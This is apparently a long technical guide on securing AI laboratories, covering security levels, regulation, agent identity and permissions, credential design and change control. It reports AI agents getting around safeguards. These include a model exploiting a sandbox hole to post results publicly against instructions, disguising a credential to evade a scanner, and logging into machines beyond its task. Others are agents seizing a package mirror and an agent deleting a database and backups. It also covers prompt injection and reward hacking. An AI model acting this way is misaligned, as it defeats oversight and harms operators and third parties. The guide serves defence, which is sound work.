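RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard for reaching it. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. It is designed to protect against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It concentrates on what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting, but leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

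RAND has since applied the same approach to know-how. Its 2026 study of algorithmic insights proposes five further levels and emphasises compartmentalisation most, which limits how many people or systems hold a complete idea. At the upper levels, this could restrict remote work, travel and ordinary conversation between researchers. That is a serious drawback in a field that advances largely through such conversation, and RAND leaves each organisation to decide which insights justify the restrictions.

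Official standards are at an earlier stage. The agenda NIST (2026) published for a July workshop includes talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the SL5 work. Four days after the workshop, NIST released a draft for comment. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) examines threats and security gaps in the infrastructure built for AI. The comment period closed on September 25.

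### Unauthorised changes and models on the inside

RAND's 2024 study covers the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and explicitly excludes their integrity, meaning protection against unauthorised changes. This affects which controls appear in the levels. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so a laboratory can make theft difficult by limiting how fast data leaves. That limit would not stop a harmful change, which travels inwards and can be a single line in a configuration file. For example, when misconfigurations caused some of Anthropic's runs to train on the model's reasoning, a limit on outgoing data would have recorded nothing unusual, because no weights went anywhere they should not have gone.

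Some SL3 measures help prevent both theft and harmful changes. Requiring approval from several people can stop either, and RAND also includes regular comparisons of systems with a trusted baseline. But a laboratory that follows only RAND's levels could guard every copy of its weights and still let any researcher alter the data or graders used to train the next version.

A model acting from inside fits the scale even less well. In the attack on Hugging Face, the model was already running and had tools, so the attack did not depend on stealing weights. Its position resembles an insider's at SL3, but RAND's third class describes people such as disgruntled employees and criminal hackers. OpenAI's agents found unknown vulnerabilities, worked around the clock and numbered about 1,200. A laboratory that plans its defences against whoever would want to steal its model may therefore prepare for an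 adversary weaker than the model itself.

Thiergart and colleagues include integrity and availability among their aims. They treat misaligned models as a distinct form of insider threat, and say that defences against them overlap substantially with defences against states. That is plausible for network isolation and code signing, although their first version contains no measures specific to misaligned models. Their design keeps experiments run by AI models outside the enclaves that hold the weights. This protects the weights, but the experiments still need their own confinement.

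The example laboratory therefore protects its repository, scheduler and checkpoint store against a criminal group or a malicious researcher. Access to them expires when a task ends, and a second person must approve changes that affect a training run. The laboratory protects its sandboxes and mirror against its own agents, which it assumes can find an unknown flaw in any single piece of software. An agent that takes over the mirror must therefore still have no route to the internet, and someone must be able to stop the run.

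### What the law requires

The most detailed official text is the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which the European Commission released on July 10, 2025. GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. The legal duties behind the code have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The safety and security chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

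A company that signs the code sets a Security Goal, which identifies the attackers its measures should withstand. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the measures include preventing unauthorised network access, protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insiders. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the protection must last for the model's entire lifecycle, so it covers training as well as release. The company must explain its goal and measures in a report to the EU's AI Office and justify any departure from the code's listed measures. The report is due only when the model goes on the market, which may be long after the riskiest experiments.

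The code mentions RAND's study as an example of relevant guidance but does not require a specific security level. An earlier version of a sample framework by METR, written to show what compliance could look like, set SL3 as the minimum. Leaving the level open gives companies more freedom but makes their security goals harder to compare.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. It must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including a model's circumvention of oversight. The law therefore addresses two of the problems that RAND's levels leave out.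 But it is mainly a transparency law, so a developer with a weak framework can comply by describing it accurately and following it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, likewise requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

Developers had written their own frameworks before most of these duties applied. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists 2025 versions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Such frameworks usually tie security measures to a model's capabilities, and developers can revise them. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control it, but withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model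 citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's governance framework shows how a company turns the laws into controls. For unreleased weights, it lists encryption, approval by several people and detailed logging. Its measures against insider threats include sandboxes that restrict outbound network traffic by default, which suggests that OpenAI counts the model among the insiders. The environment that failed in July also had sandboxes with no direct route to the internet, so an accurate description of such controls is little evidence that they will hold. The framework's risk assessments apply to models that OpenAI has released, but only in some cases to internal ones. In August, the company said it would revise its separate Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment.

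### What protection costs

Anthropic's security drive began in early April 2026 and took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of training, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers spent two to three months on the drive, it took 25 to 38 years of engineering time, not including the effect of delaying features.

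Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month that spring. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, including broken tasks, misconfigurations and openings for reward hacking. The freeze was expensive, but it removed some of the impossible and exploitable tasks that drive agents to look for other routes.

OpenAI added isolation later and under more pressure. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and on August 18 its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the July incident it had to examine paused workloads one by one, and in mid-August a significant number of Astra's workloads were still waiting to move to safer environments. Some of this delay seems to have come from adding isolation late rather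 than from isolation itself. A company that already knew which workloads used which services could have restarted the harmless ones sooner. Monitoring also continuously uses computing power.

Suppose two engineers at the example laboratory need a month to give each agent run its own credential, and a serious incident would stop all 40 researchers for two weeks. The control would take two person-months and the stoppage would lose about 20, so by this rough estimate the control saves time on average if it lowers the chance of such an incident by more than ten percentage points.

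This sum leaves out harm to others, which may exceed the laboratory's own losses. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that argues for government involvement at SL5, points out that each further layer costs much more, while many of the benefits go to society rather than to the company. The same applies on a smaller scale to the laboratory's mirror. If the laboratory's agents break into another company, that company suffers much of the harm, so a calculation based only on the laboratory's losses will lead to too little protection.

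### Where a small laboratory should start

The laws do not apply to most small laboratories. The example laboratory is far below California's revenue threshold, and the EU code's security commitment exempts models less capable than one whose weights are already public. Keeping such a model secret has little value anyway, but unauthorised changes still matter, as does what its agents can reach. A modest model with an open connection can guess weak passwords, which was enough in Anthropic's incidents.

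The first task is to draft the inventory and the permission table, which two people who know the systems could probably do in a week. The changes that need little new equipment come next: removing standing access to checkpoints, ending the shared credential and checking from inside a sandbox what it can reach. The basics of SL1 and SL2, such as multifactor authentication and prompt software updates, belong in the same period. RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) matches safeguards to each phase of an AI system's life and may suit a team without a security specialist.

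Someone also has to be responsible for the result. Under the EU code, large companies should give oversight of risk management to an executive who is not also in charge of research or products, and smaller ones should give it to at least one person. In one version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic expected a security standard for more capable models to occupy 5 to 10 per cent of employees, which would be two to four people in a laboratory of 40. One person with the authority to refuse a run would be a reasonable start.

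Only a frontier developer, whose models a state might try to steal, needs most of SL4 and SL5. These levels involve specialised hardware, guarded facilities, intensive vetting and, at the top level, physical disconnection from outside networks, which is itself a heavy burden. Thiergart and colleagues warn that nobody can add these capabilities at short notice, so such a developer has to begin years before it needs them. A small laboratory that tests a frontier model's hacking ability for someone else has little worth stealing, but for those tests it needs isolation as strong as the developer's own.

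## Controlling who and what may issue commands

The example laboratory's permission table works only if the laboratory checks every command against it. A researcher who is not allowed to overwrite a checkpoint through the store's interface might still overwrite it by starting a job that does so, or by editing a script that runs with an operator's permissions. The laboratory therefore has to apply the same rules to every route a command can take.

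### The command channels of a cluster

| Channel | Usual caller | What someone could do by misusing it |
|---|---|---|
| Remote shell | Researchers and operators | Run any program that the account on that machine allows |
| Cluster administration | Operators | Create, alter or delete any workload, and change the permissions themselves |
| Job scheduler | Researchers | Start a job that has more permissions than the person who started it |
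| Internal programming interfaces | Other programs | Read or change whatever the service holds |
| Automation pipeline | A change to the code, or a timer | Run altered code with the pipeline's stored credentials |
| Agent tool call | A model | Do anything that the program relaying the call may do |

An automation pipeline builds, tests and installs software whenever someone changes the code. Editing a file can therefore amount to giving a command, because the pipeline runs whatever the file contains, with credentials that the editor may not have. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) says the company restricts who can create, open or start its infrastructure pipelines, because they can reach stored secrets. The paper predates the Hugging Face incident by two years, so it is better evidence of how such controls work together than of what OpenAI uses today.

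### One command from request to record

Suppose a researcher at the example laboratory wants to continue training a model from a saved checkpoint. Her request to the scheduler names a version of the code, the checkpoint and the number of GPUs. The request also includes a token that the login service issued that morning, after she entered a password and a second factor. The scheduler verifies the token's signature and expiry time to establish who sent the request.

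Before starting a job, the scheduler checks whether the user's role allows them to start jobs on the project, and then examines the job itself. OpenAI's clusters used Kubernetes, a common system for running containers across many machines. Role rules limited what each user could do, and an admission controller checked each workload's privileges and network access before it started. Without the check on the job itself, anyone with permission to start jobs could start one with administrator rights over its machine, and so gain control of everything else running there.

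If the request passes, the scheduler starts the job under the job's own identity. The job's credential lets it read one checkpoint and add new ones, but gives it none of the researcher's other permissions. Faulty or malicious code in the job therefore cannot open her documents or start more jobs. The scheduler records who asked, what ran, when, and which rule allowed it. It records refusals in the same way.

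An agent's tool call goes through the same steps within a fraction of a second. The relay program outside the sandbox holds the connection to each run, so it can attach the run's identity to a call without relying on anything the model writes about itself. The relay can also hold the credentials. Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep the API keys for its models outside the test environment, so that an agent can use the service but cannot copy the key.

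### Roles, attributes and access for one task

Role-based access control attaches permissions to a position, such as researcher or operator. It is easy to read and check, but roles tend to accumulate permissions. When one person needs an extra permission, the quickest solution is to add it to the role, which gives it to everyone in that role. OpenAI tried to counter this by having GPT-4 suggest a more specific role whenever an employee searched for a resource, and having people check the suggestion.

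Attribute-based control decides whether to allow a request using facts about the principal, the object and the circumstances. A rule might let a researcher read a checkpoint if both belong to the same project and she has an open task that needs it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper for NIST, suggests that one such standard, Next Generation Access Control, would suit agents because it can change permissions when an event occurs. The drawbacks are that no simple list shows who has access to what, and that a wrong attribute changes permissions without anyone editing a rule. The example laboratory needs only its few roles and one attribute, the project.

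Either method can grant access permanently or for one task. OpenAI built a service called AccessManager, through which employees request access. A policy determines who must approve each request, and grants for sensitive resources expire unless someone renews them. If a researcher needs checkpoints on two days a month and has access only on those days, a thief who takes over her account at a random moment has about a 1 in 15 chance of being able to reach them immediately. With permanent access, the thief could always reach them. The thief could still wait for access to open or request it, which is one reason to have a person approve requests.

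The main drawback of requiring approval is the wait. If each of the 40 researchers makes two requests a week and an approver takes 20 minutes to answer each one, the laboratory loses up to 27 hours of work a week. It can reduce this loss by approving routine requests automatically and keeping the expiry time as the only control on them.

### Credentials that expire and services that check each other

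Many credentials work for anyone who holds them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026 on identity for AI agents, warns that fixed keys of this kind do not prove who is calling and often give broad access to a service. People also leave them in configuration files and logs. A credential that expires after an hour will usually stop working before anyone finds it there.

Short-lived credentials require a system that issues them automatically and can recognise a new workload that has no credential yet. SPIRE, a program that implements the SPIFFE standard for giving workloads cryptographic identities, can do this. It issues an identity after checking facts that the platform can observe, such as which machine and container the workload is running in, so the workload never needs a permanent secret to request temporary credentials.

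Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a private key that the caller must use with each request, so a thief who finds only the token in a log cannot use it. The method gives much less protection against an agent that can read both the token and the key in its own sandbox, so the relay is a better place to keep them.

Services also need mutual authentication, in which the caller and the service each prove their identity before exchanging anything else. This prevents an impostor from collecting tokens by posing as the package mirror, or sending a false score by posing as a grader. Anthropic began requiring mutual authentication for its internal services during its spring security drive, when it also retired some shared services. Mutual authentication would have stopped an unrelated workload from sending commands to Amazon's sandboxes, provided the sandboxes also had a list of permitted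 callers. But an expired certificate can cause an outage, and a mirror that an attacker has taken over still passes the check because it has valid credentials.

### A second person, and emergencies

If a second person must approve an action, one stolen account or one malicious employee cannot complete it alone. OpenAI requires this approval for access to storage that contains model weights and for merging code into the branch from which it deploys infrastructure. Approval is effective only if the approver sees the exact command and the system refuses to run a different one under the same approval.

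People stop reading approval requests when they get too many. Attackers exploit this by sending login prompts to an employee's phone until the employee accepts one. The example laboratory therefore requires a second person's approval only for a few rare actions that are hard to reverse: deleting checkpoints, copying weights out of the store, changing the permission rules and switching off a safeguard.

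An operator will eventually need to take one of these actions at night, when nobody is awake to approve it. The laboratory can give its three operators an emergency account that works without prior approval, alerts all of them as soon as anyone uses it and expires after an hour. A colleague reviews the session on the next working day. Agents cannot use the account, because an agent with an impossible task might treat any refusal as an emergency.

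Emergency access will become routine if it is faster than the normal process and nobody asks why it was used. The laboratory can count the uses each month and treat a repeated reason as a fault in the ordinary permissions. For example, if operators keep using the emergency account to clear a full disk, they need a narrow permission to clear disks. Operators should never need emergency access to stop a job, and the permission table already lets them stop any job.

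OpenAI also allows exceptions for research that does not fit the rules, with other safeguards to compensate. Each exception needs an end date, because without one it becomes standing access.

### Agents as principals

Official guidance now broadly supports giving each agent its own identity. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released joint guidance on adopting AI agents. According to the trade publication Enterprise Security Tech, the guidance recommends giving every agent a distinct identity and tightly limited privileges. NIST likewise wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system operating them. It says people commonly share their own passwords and keys with agents instead, so nobody can tell the person's actions from the agent's.

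NIST's most specific guidance is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on October 27. Its ten principles, summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, include that an agent's identity should be traceable to whoever launched it and that its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The system should also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and record the agent's actions where the agent cannot alter the record.

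These are principles rather than a tested design. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten, and its practice guide, with example implementations, is still to come. Booth and colleagues had asked in February how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and their paper drew more than 600 responses. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

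That project mainly concerns companies that deploy agents. On October 16, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers on incidents during training and evaluation. The practices include limiting agents to the information, systems and tools that a task needs, and using infrastructure only once where possible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Developers should also expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

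A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices name the model, its surrounding software, the host and the network as layers to monitor, but neglect identity, meaning the tokens and accounts through which an agent acts. His company has a commercial interest in security, but the July incident supports his argument, since new administrator accounts on OpenAI's mirror were among the clearest early signs of trouble.

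Separate identities also have to be managed. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, lists three problems: identities that outlive their agents, unused credentials that others can exploit, and "identity drift", in which an agent's abilities change while its permissions stay the same. The example laboratory would create 24,000 run identities a day, so it must delete each one automatically when the run ends. Drift is a particular danger where the weights change every few hours. The laboratory can tie each agent's permissions to a model version, so that a new version has to qualify for them again.

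### The confused deputy

The case against letting an agent use its owner's permissions goes back to a much simpler program. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler, a program that translates source code, kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files there. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

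Each program had worked as intended. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write to the directory, and the compiler wrote where the customer had asked. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, with no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a way to switch between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had become so complicated that Hardy once counted fourteen "ands" and "ors" in them.

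His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The compiler would have one capability for its statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the output file. A customer without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

The same problem persists in modern services. Alan Karp, a computer scientist, notes that many services still open files with their own credentials, so each needs permission to read anything that any user might name. OpenAI's mirror became a deputy of this kind when agents used its internet access for their own requests.

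An agent with its owner's permissions is easier to confuse than a compiler because it reads bug reports, web pages and other agents' messages, any of which can contain text that the model follows as a command. This attack is known as prompt injection. Capabilities help less here than they did at Tymshare, where the compiler's code fixed which file received the statistics. A model chooses which permission to use after reading all its input, so someone who controls part of that input can influence the choice.

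An agent is therefore safer with fewer permissions. If a coding agent at the example laboratory had its owner's permissions, a sentence hidden in a bug report could lead it to start a job or read a checkpoint. With its own identity and narrower permissions, it can only read the repository and propose changes. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* quotes Rudolf Rojas, who leads security for an IT programme at the US Department of Agriculture, as saying, "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles."

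### Why an instruction is not an access control

An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. In an internal evaluation, the model found a significant improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack. The contest's instructions were to submit results publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox should have blocked the connection, but the model spent an hour looking for a vulnerability, found one and posted its result.

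The order to use only Slack and the contest's rules were both text, so whether the result stayed private depended on which the model gave more weight. A working access control blocks an action whatever the model decides. The sandbox was such a control, and it had stopped earlier models, which looked less persistently for a way out and gave up on posting. The hole in the sandbox was not enough by itself to let this model post, because GitHub accepts submissions only from registered accounts. The model must also have been able to use a credential that could post there, and OpenAI does not say whose it was.

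OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, so withdrawing a permission afterwards could not make the result private again. Six successive record entries cite the submission.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its task. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained a credential, so the model disguised the credential and told the user why. The scanner checked only one action at a time, and the disguised version looked harmless. OpenAI suspended access to the model and built a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

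In one of those missed actions, a machine the model had been using disappeared, and the model logged into the same employee's other machines for no good reason. It also tried to log into colleagues' machines and failed. Most likely, it had inherited the employee's permissions and no one else's. If its identity had been limited to one machine, it could not have logged into any of the others.

OpenAI has reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access. That report covers one model's internal use under close monitoring. The evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack lacked such monitoring.

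Clear instructions are still worth writing. Anthropic asks its testing partners to phrase limits as orders, such as telling the model not to access the internet, rather than as claims that it has no access. An order still applies if the environment is misconfigured, and a monitor can check the model's actions against it.

### Identity, narrower permissions or approval

Giving each agent its own identity lets the laboratory tell agents apart and revoke one agent's access without affecting the others. It does not reduce what an agent can do, so an agent with an administrator's role still has all of an administrator's permissions.

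Giving an agent only those of its owner's permissions that the task requires directly limits the damage it can do. OAuth, the usual standard for delegating access, does this with tokens that list what the holder may do. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, can describe a particular action in detail. Transaction tokens, which are still under development, would carry the limits along when one agent calls another, so that the second agent does not get more authority than the first. OpenAI's long-running model caused a problem of this sort when it started a second coding agent with the approval prompts and sandbox turned off, although its task did not need that.

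Permissions that are too narrow make the task impossible, which can lead an agent to look for a workaround, as happened in OpenAI's spreadsheet task. Whoever narrows the permissions should check that the agent can still complete the task, and give it an accepted way to report that it is stuck.

Asking a person to approve individual actions can catch problems nobody foresaw. In May 2026, an agent at the software company PocketOS ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that the company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. A confirmation prompt would have given someone the chance to refuse. Denying the agent permission to delete backups would have protected them without a prompt.

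Approval also scales badly. If each of the example laboratory's 24,000 daily runs needed one approval, and each approval took 30 seconds, approvals would take 200 hours a day, or the full working day of 25 people. At the event where Rojas spoke, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop, but Rojas doubted that agencies have the staff for it. Given these figures, Rojas's doubt is justified for a training cluster. The laboratory gives every agent an identity and narrow permissions, and asks people to approve only its coding agents' riskier actions.

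### One shared credential or one for each run

The example laboratory's agent runs initially shared a single credential for the package mirror. Suppose this credential lasted 90 days and allowed both reading and writing. The laboratory replaced it by issuing each run a separate read-only credential that lasted one hour.

| | Shared credential | Credential for each run |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that use it during its life | 2,160,000 | 1 |
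| What a thief can do on the mirror | Read, add and replace packages | Read packages |
| Longest possible exposure | 90 days | 1 hour |
| Average exposure if stolen at a random time | 45 days | 30 minutes |
| Runs interrupted if the laboratory revokes it | 1,000 | 1 |
| What the mirror's log can show | That some run made the request | Which run made the request |

The difference in time is a factor of 2,160, but the write access may matter more. A thief who replaces a package on the first day can affect every later run that installs it, and the altered package stays on the mirror after the credential expires. The shared credential is also harder to revoke, because revoking it stops all 1,000 current runs, which gives staff a strong reason to wait when they are unsure whether a leak is real.

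Short lifetimes limit how long a leaked credential works, but they do not make leaks less common. Suppose that each run independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing its credential, and that nobody notices a leak and revokes the credential. Over 90 days, the laboratory should expect about two leaks under either arrangement. With the shared credential, a thief who finds the first leak immediately would have write access for an average of about 53 of the 90 days, counting 90-day periods with no leak as zero. With separate credentials, the leaks would add up to about one hour of read access.

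Issuing about one credential every four seconds takes little computing power, but the issuing service becomes a target. Anyone who steals its signing key can create valid credentials for any run, so the key belongs in the control plane, where no agent can reach it. Runs longer than an hour need renewed credentials, and the renewal process needs as much protection as issuing the first credential. At OpenAI, agents became administrators of the mirror through a flaw in the renewal process.

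An agent can still misuse its own credential during the hour it is valid, and a "read-only" credential restricts the agent only as far as the mirror enforces it, as OpenAI's "reader credential" showed. The laboratory has to try writing to the mirror with one of the new credentials and confirm that every attempt fails. It also has to check what the mirror does when an agent requests a package it does not hold, because a read request can still make the mirror connect to the internet.

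## Controlling changes to code, weights and training state

A researcher at the example laboratory can log in properly, stay within her permissions and still ruin a model, because her job involves making changes. One wrong line in a grader can train every later version of the model to cheat. Checking who gave a command does not catch this, so the laboratory also has to know what each job will run and load, who approved it, and whether anyone has altered it since.

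### What can alter a model

Anyone who can change an input to training can change a model's weights without editing them directly. After training, the model's behaviour also depends on the software that runs it and on its system prompt, the text that a company places before every conversation. The example laboratory allows only one kind of process to write each of these.

| What can alter the model | What may write it | What only reads it |
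|---|---|---|
| Training code | The repository, when it merges a reviewed change | The build service and training jobs |
| Training data | Data-preparation jobs, which add new versions | Training jobs |
| Reward functions and environments | The repository, after a review and a test run | The trainer and the grading sandboxes |
| Run settings | The repository, as for code | The scheduler and training jobs |
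| Checkpoints | The training job that produces them | Later training jobs, evaluations and serving machines |
| System prompts | The repository, as for code | Serving machines |
| Serving software | The build service | Serving machines |

The middle column lists no people or agent runs. Researchers and coding agents propose changes, and a program applies them once they have passed the checks. However, the record of each finished attempt is training data, so an agent has some influence on the weights no matter how tightly the laboratory confines it. The relay outside the sandbox writes that record, which stops the agent from editing it afterwards, but the record can still be wrong. In some of the OpenAI transcripts that METR examined, the recorded command differed from the one that ran.

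Configuration settings deserve the same review as code. Misconfigurations caused training runs at Anthropic to train on the model's written reasoning by mistake, and a reviewer who checked only the training algorithm would have found nothing wrong.

### Hashes and signatures

Most of these checks rely on two tools from cryptography. The first is a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number called its hash. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. A laboratory that keeps the hash somewhere safe can therefore check later whether the file has changed.

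This fails if an attacker can replace the stored hash along with the file, so laboratories also use digital signatures. The signer holds a private key and gives everyone else a matching public key. To sign a file, the signer combines the private key with the file's hash to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact hash. An attacker who alters the file can compute its new hash but cannot sign it without the private key.

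### From a proposed change to a running job

*Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes how Google controls changes to ordinary software. Borg schedules Google's jobs, and the company reports launching more than four billion containers a week. The controls are meant to prevent any employee acting alone, or anyone using one employee's stolen account, from running code that can access user data.

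An engineer submits a change to the shared repository, where at least one other engineer must approve it. A build service then turns the approved code into a program in a locked-down environment, separate from employees, so nobody can add unreviewed code before the program is finished. The service signs a provenance record that lists the source code, the other software that went into the build, the build settings and the hash of the finished program.

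When someone asks Borg to start the program, an automatic check compares the provenance record with a policy for that service. Normally, the program must come from submitted code, and its launch settings must also have been reviewed. Borg gives a cryptographic identity only to jobs that pass, and a job needs that identity to read any data. The check applies even to people who have permission to start jobs.

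Google repeats the check at least once a day for as long as the job runs, partly because engineers can skip the first check in an emergency. To do so, they have to give a reason, and the system logs a reference to a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it similarly used automation to enforce its machines' expected configuration on every change to the infrastructure, usually several times a day.

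Two of the gaps Google acknowledges are very important for AI. It often cannot review outside developers' changes to open-source software as strictly as changes to its own code, and AI training depends heavily on open-source software. It also exempts some work from human review before deployment, notably "iterative development of machine learning code", and relies there on alternative controls that it does not describe. Such development is most of what an AI laboratory does. A researcher may change an experiment dozens of times in a day and discard nearly all the versions, so having a colleague approve each one would take a lot of time for little added protection.

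Google has a looser policy for services without sensitive data. They may run unreviewed code, provided that Google can trace the program to its source, which it keeps for at least 18 months. As a compromise, the example laboratory applies this rule to small experiments. Their jobs may run unreviewed code, but cannot add checkpoints to the series from which the laboratory serves its models or continues its main training runs. If an experiment works, the researcher must get the code reviewed and repeat the run, which is annoying but needed far less often than a review of every edit would be.

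Google later turned the main ideas into an open framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). The levels in SLSA's *Build* track run from 0, which requires nothing, to 3. Level 1 requires a provenance record, which mostly helps against mistakes. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to sign the record, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a platform hardened against tampering during the build. Version 1.2 brought back a separate track for source code, which version 1.0 had dropped.

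Google (2023) has argued for applying SLSA to machine-learning models too. A training run resembles a build, since it turns code, data and settings into a checkpoint. To match SLSA level 3, the training platform would have to sign the record with a key that the researcher's own code cannot reach. An outsider who doubts a software build can often run it again and compare the results. A large training run is harder to check this way because it takes weeks and rarely produces exactly the same weights twice, so people have to trust the platform's record more than they would for ordinary software.

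### Storage that nobody can overwrite

Write-once storage accepts new files but prevents anyone from changing or deleting an existing one until a set date. A criminal case in Beijing illustrates what can happen without it. According to IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, a company moved one department's files to a new cluster and told staff they no longer had permission to use the old one. Everyone confirmed receiving the message, but at least one old login still worked.

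In September 2024 an engineer from that department logged in to the old cluster. He did not find his department's folder, so he opened another department's, entered a command to delete everything in it, and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours before the operators stopped it, and it affected about 89 terabytes of models and training data. A court sentenced the engineer to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay the company about 204,000 yuan. His appeal failed in June 2026.

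The company had announced that a permission was withdrawn but had not changed anything on the machines. Closing the account would have prevented the deletion, as would write-once storage, which blocks delete commands even from a valid account.

The drawback is the space it takes up. If the example laboratory saves a 140-gigabyte checkpoint every hour, one run fills about 100 terabytes in a month. The laboratory therefore locks each checkpoint for 30 days, after which an operator may delete it with a second person's approval.

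### Signing a model, and what the signature leaves open

In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for signing models of any size and format. The tool came from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), with project leads from Google, the chip company NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. OpenSSF points out that the team that trains a large model generally doesn't put it into service, so the team that does needs a way to check what it has received.

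A large checkpoint consists of many files, so the signer hashes each one, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The recipient recomputes the hashes and compares them with those in the manifest. The tool works with ordinary key pairs, certificates and Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to a login identity so nobody has to keep a long-lived key secure. Sigstore's public service publishes a record of each signature, so a laboratory with an unreleased model may prefer to use its own keys.

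The recipient also has to specify whose signature it expects, because a machine that accepted any valid signature would load a file that an attacker had signed with their own key. In the examples in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the command that verifies a model takes a claimed identity as an input.

Even a careful signature check proves only that the expected signer signed these exact files. The signature would still be valid if the training data had been poisoned, the grader had rewarded cheating, or someone had sabotaged the trainer before the laboratory signed the model. An old checkpoint with a known fault also keeps its valid signature.

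A fuller provenance record helps a laboratory clean up after tampering. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) aims to work towards tamper-proof records of a model's metadata, meaning the facts about how it was made. If such a record links each checkpoint to the versions of the data, code and environments used to produce it, a laboratory that finds a poisoned dataset can look up every model built using it.

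### Checkpoints that run code when a machine opens them

Some checkpoint formats can contain instructions as well as the numbers they are meant to store. The best known is pickle, Python's built-in method for saving objects. PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, has long used it for checkpoints. A pickle file is a short program for rebuilding the saved object. The program can call a function by name, and whoever wrote the file chooses the function. It runs as soon as a machine opens the file, with all the permissions of the job that opened it. A training or serving machine usually has much broader permissions than a sandbox.

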